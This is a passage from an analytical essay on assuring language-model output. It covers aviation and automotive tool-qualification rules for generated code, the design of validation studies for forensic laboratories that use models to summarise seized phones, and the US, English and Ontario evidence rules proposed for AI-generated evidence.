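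The savings could be larger if models also drafted tests and proofs, since verification takes most of the time in this example. Philipp's experience suggests that proofs can take much less work. The cost objection is therefore most convincing when developers use a model only to write code.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) argue in *What's Your Context* that general-purpose AI can be too complex for assurance methods designed for a specific context. They are mainly concerned with AI inside safety-critical systems. The objection is weaker for generated code, because DO-178C's checks apply to the code itself and an error is equally dangerous whether a person or a model wrote it.

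The amount of checking DO-178C requires is based on experience with people and conventional tools. A model may make different mistakes, or repeat one mistake across requirements, code and tests. The experiments on reviewers don't show whether the required checks catch these mistakes as often as they catch human ones, because none of the experiments tested the full set of level A checks.

*Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, in NASA's software engineering handbook, recommends that projects keep AI out of safety-critical applications unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls. It adds that there is not yet a provable way to certify AI for safety-critical roles, so projects must maintain human oversight and independent verification.

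Most of NASA's guidance concerns AI that makes decisions inside a system, and it is unclear how far the recommendation applies to a model that only writes code for engineers to verify. The guidance does cover agents that use tools, and the page links to a separate handbook requirement for automatically generated source code. NASA also encourages using AI tools to find defects, provided that assurance staff validate the tools and their results. The independent verification that NASA requires would also allow an aviation developer to use a model without qualifying it.

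### AI on the aircraft and AI in the design office

Most new aviation rules on AI concern systems that people use in operations, such as a camera system that detects other aircraft. They don't determine whether an engineer may use a model to write conventional code. Once approved, the spoiler function runs on the aircraft without any AI.

EASA's main AI project is rulemaking task RMT.0742. In November 2025, EASA published the task's first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that it is limited to certain kinds of machine learning and leaves generative AI, including language models, for later. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA also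 deliberately restricted how critical the AI systems may be at first, and ruled out safety-related systems that keep learning in use.

The public comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

EASA also published Proposed Issue 3 of its AI concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. EASA's announcement describes it as technical guidance that now covers more AI techniques and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The agency treats tools separately. Waller's late 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as a strand of work alongside the rulemaking task and the concept paper.

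The FAA says the primary purpose of its July 2024 AI roadmap is to find a way to assure the safety of AI in aircraft during flight, although the roadmap also covers using AI to improve safety. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the roadmap's principle that the system designer is responsible for meeting requirements. The roadmap sets out principles and plans, so the FAA's 2017 circular remains the practical guide for a developer who uses a model to write code.

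The industry standards are divided in a similar way. A forthcoming standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers aeronautical products that contain AI, judging by its title on the EUROCAE website. Its publication was planned for the end of 2026, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), workshop slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems.

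Tool qualification rules will take longer to change. EUROCAE's *WG-117* page gives June 2029 as the target for revising DO-330's European equivalent and lists no revision of DO-178C or DO-333. Developers will probably have to apply the 2011 rules to language models for several more years.

### Tool confidence in the car industry

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, also takes account of the checks that follow a tool. The developer first decides whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the product or cause someone to miss one. If so, the developer judges how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or detect that error. The result is a tool confidence level:

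| Confidence that the process will prevent or detect the tool's error | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| High | TCL1 | None |
| Medium | TCL2 | Required |
| Low | TCL3 | Required, by more demanding methods for the most critical functions |

A language model that writes brake software could therefore be used without qualification if later checks are good enough, as in aviation. In aviation, the decision depends on whether someone has verified the output, while ISO 26262 requires a judgement about how well the checks work. Evidence about reviewers is relevant to that judgement, and in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants corrected only 39% of the silent faults in generated code. Review of that quality could not justify high confidence, so a car manufacturer would also need strong tests, static analysis or proof.

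Car manufacturers may get more specific guidance from ISO 22440, a draft standard on functional safety and AI. According to ELISA, the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

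## How forensic validation and evidence rules treat model output

An aircraft supplier does not have to qualify a model that writes code, because engineers verify the code. A forensic laboratory runs the model on new messages in every case, so it has to know in advance how often the method is wrong. A judge then decides whether a jury should hear the result.

### What a laboratory must show

Validation under the Forensic Science Regulator's code starts with a specification. A testable one might require the model to list every exchange in which the device's owner arranges to meet someone during a stated week, cite the messages, and report if there are none. "Summarise the messages" is too vague, because nobody could say which omissions are errors. The laboratory also sets limits of use, which might exclude voice messages, photographs and any language other than English.

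A laboratory validating a method measures its false-positive and false-negative rates on known samples. If a supplier or another laboratory has already validated the method, ISO/IEC 17025 still requires the new user to confirm that it can perform the method properly. A laboratory that changes a validated method must work out what the change affects, and validate the method again if the original validation results may no longer hold.

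SWGDE's guidance on digital evidence cautions about error rates and recommends finding the conditions that trigger errors, because faults in conventional forensic tools are mostly systematic. For example, a tool that misreads the timestamps of one version of a chat app will fail on every phone with that version and on no others, so an average error rate over all phones would describe neither group. A language model needs evidence of both its error rate and the conditions that trigger its errors, because it can have systematic weaknesses, such as local slang, and can also give different answers to the same request.

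### The demand for measured error rates

In September 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed forensic methods that compare features, such as fingerprints and marks on bullets. It argued that a method relying on human judgement is scientifically valid only if studies have measured its error rate. In these "black-box" studies, many examiners judge samples whose true answers the researchers know. The researchers count the errors without needing to explain how the examiners reached their decisions.

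A fingerprint study for the FBI found six false matches in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people, or about 1 in 605. PCAST wanted juries to also hear the upper 95% confidence bound, which was 1 in 306. For a smaller study in Miami-Dade, that bound was 1 in 18.

In a January 2021 statement, the US Department of Justice disputed that only black-box studies of the kind PCAST described could validate a method or establish its error rate. Other critics objected that the average error rate of volunteers who know they are in a study is not the error rate of a particular examiner on a particular print.

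Error rates also depend on how researchers count inconclusive answers. Suppose examiners compare 100 pairs of prints from different people, wrongly match one, correctly exclude 59 and call 40 inconclusive. The false-positive rate is 1% across all pairs but 1.7% across the conclusive ones. A model that often answers "the messages do not show this" would raise the same problem, so a laboratory should report such answers separately.

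The critics are right that an average cannot settle an individual case, but testing on samples that resemble the case is a better response than giving the jury no figure. PCAST's approach also suits language models because nobody can follow their calculations.

### A validation study for phone summaries

The study should treat each phone as one trial, because the messages on a phone are not independent of each other. A false negative is a phone whose summary omits at least one relevant exchange. A false positive is a phone with no relevant exchanges whose summary describes one. Measuring both error rates requires two sets of phones, one with relevant exchanges and one without.

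Suppose the laboratory wants 95% confidence that each error rate is below 5%. If no errors occur, the 3/*n* rule gives about 60 phones per set, and the exact number is 59. Allowing for a few errors takes more phones:

| Errors allowed | Phones needed to show a rate below 5% | Phones needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

The laboratory has to choose a row before it starts, because otherwise it could keep adding phones until the method passed. The top row requires the fewest phones, but a good method with a true error rate of 1% would fail that test 45% of the time by chance. With 153 phones and three errors allowed, the same method would fail only 7% of the time.

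A validation test could use two sets of 153 phones each. On the first set, people who had no part in writing the request plant exchanges that arrange a meeting, some in slang and some spread over several days. The second set contains ordinary conversation, including material that might mislead a model, such as a joke about a fight or a discussion of kitchen knives. Planted messages may be easier to find than real ones, so some phones in each set should come from closed cases. Two examiners would have to read the full contents of those phones to establish the right answers.

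The laboratory then freezes the method, meaning the model version, the wording of the prompt, the temperature, the extraction software and the program that divides the messages into passages. The first run on each phone counts towards the error rates.

The laboratory also runs the model ten times on each of 20 of the phones to measure how much the output varies. If an exchange is missing from three of the ten summaries, an examiner who runs the model once has roughly a 30% chance of missing it. These extra runs don't enlarge the sample, since they use the same phones. If the laboratory decides to run the model five times in every case and merge the results, it must validate that procedure, because merging collects false findings as well as true ones.

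Two people independently compare every claim with the messages it cites and record whether it is supported, unsupported, or true but tied to the wrong source. If each summary of a phone with planted exchanges contains 20 claims, the first runs produce 3,060 claims. The repeated runs add 1,800 if half of the 20 phones have planted exchanges. At two minutes per claim, each checker needs 162 hours, excluding any claims about phones without planted exchanges.

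Suppose the model reports something on two of the empty phones and misses an exchange on nine of the others. It passes on false positives, since the upper bound on that error rate is about 4%. It fails on false negatives, where the upper bound is about 10%, so the laboratory could not use it to report that a phone contains no such exchange. The laboratory could write a narrower specification in which the model only suggests messages for an examiner to read, alongside a keyword search. It would then have to test that combination, preferably on new phones. If most of the nine misses involve the same slang, that points to a limit on the model's use that the overall rate would not show.

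### After the supplier updates the model

A new model version may be better on average and still worse at this task. How much the laboratory has to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Both error rates, the repeated runs and the source checks |
| The laboratory rewords its standard request | The same, because the wording is part of the method |
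| The extraction software changes | A comparison of old and new extractions from the same phones, and the full study if the model would receive materially different text |
| Cases start to involve another language or app | Tests on new phones of that kind |
| Only the layout of the report changes | A check that every claim and citation survives |

The laboratory can keep its task definition and acceptance criteria. It can also reuse the test phones, unless it has used them to choose between models or improve the request, in which case it needs new ones.

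The laboratory should compare which phones each version gets wrong, as well as how many. If the old and new versions each miss exchanges on three phones, but not the same three, the error rate is unchanged, yet the old advice about which phones need closer reading no longer applies.

A supplier may alter a hosted model without announcing it. Testing it on 20 known phones every morning would catch a severe deterioration, but 20 correct results show only that the error rate is probably below 14%. Keeping a copy of the model on the laboratory's own computers is safer and lets the laboratory rerun the method if the case returns on appeal years later.

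### Keeping the suspicion out of the request

Suggestion can change a forensic result even when the evidence stays the same. In an experiment published in 2006, Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had matched years earlier. They told the examiners that the prints came from a well-known mistaken identification. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match.

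One safeguard is to release case information in stages. A case manager who knows what investigators suspect sends the examiner only the phone and the relevant dates. The examiner runs the standard request, which mentions neither the stabbing nor a suspect, and saves the summary. The manager then releases further details, such as nicknames or the address of the scene, and the examiner runs a second request. Anyone can later see which findings appeared only after the manager released those details. By contrast, the engineer in *Laake v. 3M* put the desired conclusion in the request.

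In blind checking, a second examiner reads a selection of the messages and lists the relevant exchanges without seeing the model's summary. Because this happens after the model has produced its output, it can't stop a loaded request from slanting the summary, but it can expose the slant when the examiner's list differs from it. Running the same model again is a poor substitute because it may repeat the mistake.

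Neither safeguard is complete, because the messages themselves may mention the stabbing, and withholding a nickname may cause the model to miss a meeting. The laboratory can measure the danger by testing the model on the 153 empty phones again, this time asking for evidence that the owner planned an attack. If the number of phones with false findings rises from two to 20, the wording of the request strongly affects the rate of false findings.

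### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal courts. The party offering the testimony must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

Judges often assess reliability using factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, but they need not apply every factor. In 1999 the Court ruled that judges must also assess the reliability of testimony from engineers and other experts whose knowledge is not strictly scientific.

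| Daubert factor | What it would mean for the phone summary |
|---|---|
| Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so? | The laboratory's validation study, on phones like the one in the case |
| Peer review and publication | Whether outside specialists have examined that study |
| Known or potential error rate | Both error rates, with their upper bounds |
| Standards that control its use | A fixed model version, a standard request and rules for checking sources |
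| General acceptance in the field | Acceptance of this use by examiners, as opposed to the popularity of chatbots |

An examiner who relies on a model has to satisfy Rule 702, but the rule does not clearly apply to a police officer who merely prints out the model's answer, because the officer isn't testifying as an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes this gap. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the evidence rules.

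### Proposed Rule 707

The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's four conditions to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. According to the National Law Review, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. Public comment ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. Furman reports that of 59 written comments, three supported the rule as drafted, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it.

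On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to proceed. It preferred a revised draft, which covers "artificial intelligence" evidence instead of "machine-generated" evidence and requires notice to the other side. The draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though not necessarily in front of the jury. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

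Under the draft's explanatory note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether independent bodies have evaluated it, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find that result unreliable. But an expert could overcome this by explaining how the developer trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that it seldom errs. For a language model, the expert would therefore rely mainly on the validation study.

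The Standing Committee, which supervises the rule-making, met on 3–4 June and left draft Rule 707 and a proposal on deepfakes for revision and further study. At expert panels in Boston on 15 October, speakers struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reported on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 is not in force and is unlikely to take effect soon. Furman estimated that the deepfake proposal would not have applied until December 2028 even if the committee had published it in the summer of 2026.

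### Whether courts need the rule

The Justice Department says the problem has yet to appear in court and that judges can already demand an expert. In its letter, the department forecast "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Federal public defenders told the committee that they already see such evidence. Nicole Owens, a defender from Idaho, distinguished a plain copy of a phone, which may need no expert, from the output of an AI tool that looks for patterns or relationships in the copied data. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, warned that a judge could now admit such AI output through a lay witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

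The defenders have the better argument in criminal cases. If prosecutors do not have to give notice that AI produced a finding, defence lawyers may not know there is anything to challenge, so a lack of reported disputes proves little.

Other objections concern the wording. The published draft exempted "simple scientific instruments", and the American Association for Justice (2026), which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that courts could not apply the exemption consistently. One listed example, a mercury thermometer, is not a machine. The revised draft drops the exemption. At a hearing in January, a witness wanted separate standards for machines, so that judges would not have to translate rules written for human experts (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The committee replies that a model's output would then face one test when an expert presents it and another when no expert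 does.

Among the rule's opponents, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence by letting parties offer it without an expert. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks how anyone could test such evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. Requiring an expert every time would meet both concerns but raise costs for people with little money. Secrecy is another obstacle because a reliability hearing would probably require error rates and details of training data that vendors are reluctant to reveal (National Law Review, *Ai Forensic Tools*, 2026).

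### Treating the model's answer as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes leaving the expert rules alone and extending the rule against hearsay to statements by AI. Hearsay is a person's out-of-court statement, offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions. Bellin argues that nothing clearly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). If the definition of hearsay covered AI statements, the officer could repeat the answer only under an exception.

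For the seized phone, this would keep the owner's messages under the present rules but treat the statement in the model's summary that the owner "arranged to meet the victim" as hearsay. The prosecution would then have a good reason to show the jury the messages themselves.

Furman's committee considers the existing hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin could reply that this is a reason to exclude the statement. The hearsay exceptions are a harder problem because one admits routine business records, and a laboratory that runs every phone through a model might claim that its summaries qualify. Unless judges also examined the method, an unreliable summary could reach the jury without a reported error rate.

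### Declarations in England and prompts in Ontario

The Civil Justice Council issued its final report on 29 October 2026, with 15 recommendations for civil courts in England and Wales. Experts would have to make a declaration if AI "generates or influences the substantive content" of their report. Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) gives the definitions. AI generates content if it produces or modifies the content, even unintentionally. AI influences content if it writes none of the content but affects how someone selects, analyses, develops or evaluates it.

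That second definition matters for forensic work because a model that picks 1,000 messages out of 100,000 for an examiner to read has influenced the report even if the examiner writes every word. The declaration would have to include enough information for the other side to test the method, and where necessary the name of the tool. Spell checking would need no declaration under the approach in the Civil Justice Council's *Interim Report and Consultation Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026).

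Ordinary witnesses would face a stricter rule than experts and have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. The Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* explains that witnesses should give evidence in their own words, while the court needs to scrutinise an expert's method. The Civil Justice Council's report rejects any general duty to ask permission to use AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026).

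These recommendations are not yet in force, and they concern civil cases, so they would not cover a stabbing trial. In criminal cases, an expert's report must already include the information the court may need to decide whether the opinion is reliable enough to admit. If the opinion relies on a model's output, the report should include the validation results.

Ontario's draft rules, also for civil cases, would let a court require a party to identify the AI system, its training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to supply evidence that the output is valid and reliable. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee that drafted the rules, gives the example that asking a model to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues produces a materially different result from asking it to compare the employee's *lack* of productivity (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure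 rules on AI-generated evidence*).

Prompts may also reveal a lawyer's strategy, so the draft leaves their disclosure to the judge. A party could keep them private, but the judge might then exclude the evidence. This compromise is sensible for prompts, but training data is more difficult because a laboratory that rents a commercial model probably can't obtain a description of the data used to train it. The Toronto Lawyers' Association argued during consultation that existing rules already cover AI evidence. The final text had still not appeared on 18 November, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

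### What disclosure, validation and cross-examination can reveal

Disclosure shows what happened in a particular case, but Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026) explains that in US federal courts it may not extend to an AI-generated draft if the expert took a substantial part in creating the draft. Validation measures how often a method errs over many cases, but it can't identify the error in the case at hand. Cross-examination tests what the expert understood and checked.

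| Problem with the phone summary | Disclosure | Validation | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request suggested the answer | Shows the wording | Measures the effect of such wording, if the study included it | Can bring out why the examiner chose it |
| The summary missed a message | Helps if the other side gets all the messages and searches them | Gives the rate of such omissions | Shows whether anyone read the messages the model didn't select |
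| A claim has no source | Lets the other side look up each citation | Gives the rate of unsupported claims | Forces the examiner to point to a message or withdraw the claim |
| The supplier changed the model after validation | Shows the mismatch, if the laboratory recorded the versions | The old study may no longer apply | Shows whether the examiner knew |

Questioning an expert is unlikely on its own to reveal that a model's summary left out a message nobody read, because the expert can be sincere and well prepared but still wrong. A defence team with the full extraction could search for the missing message itself, if it has the time and money. If the officer presenting the summary in court only ran the tool, cross-examination reveals little beyond the officer's ignorance of the method, and the defence has to depend on the records and the validation study.
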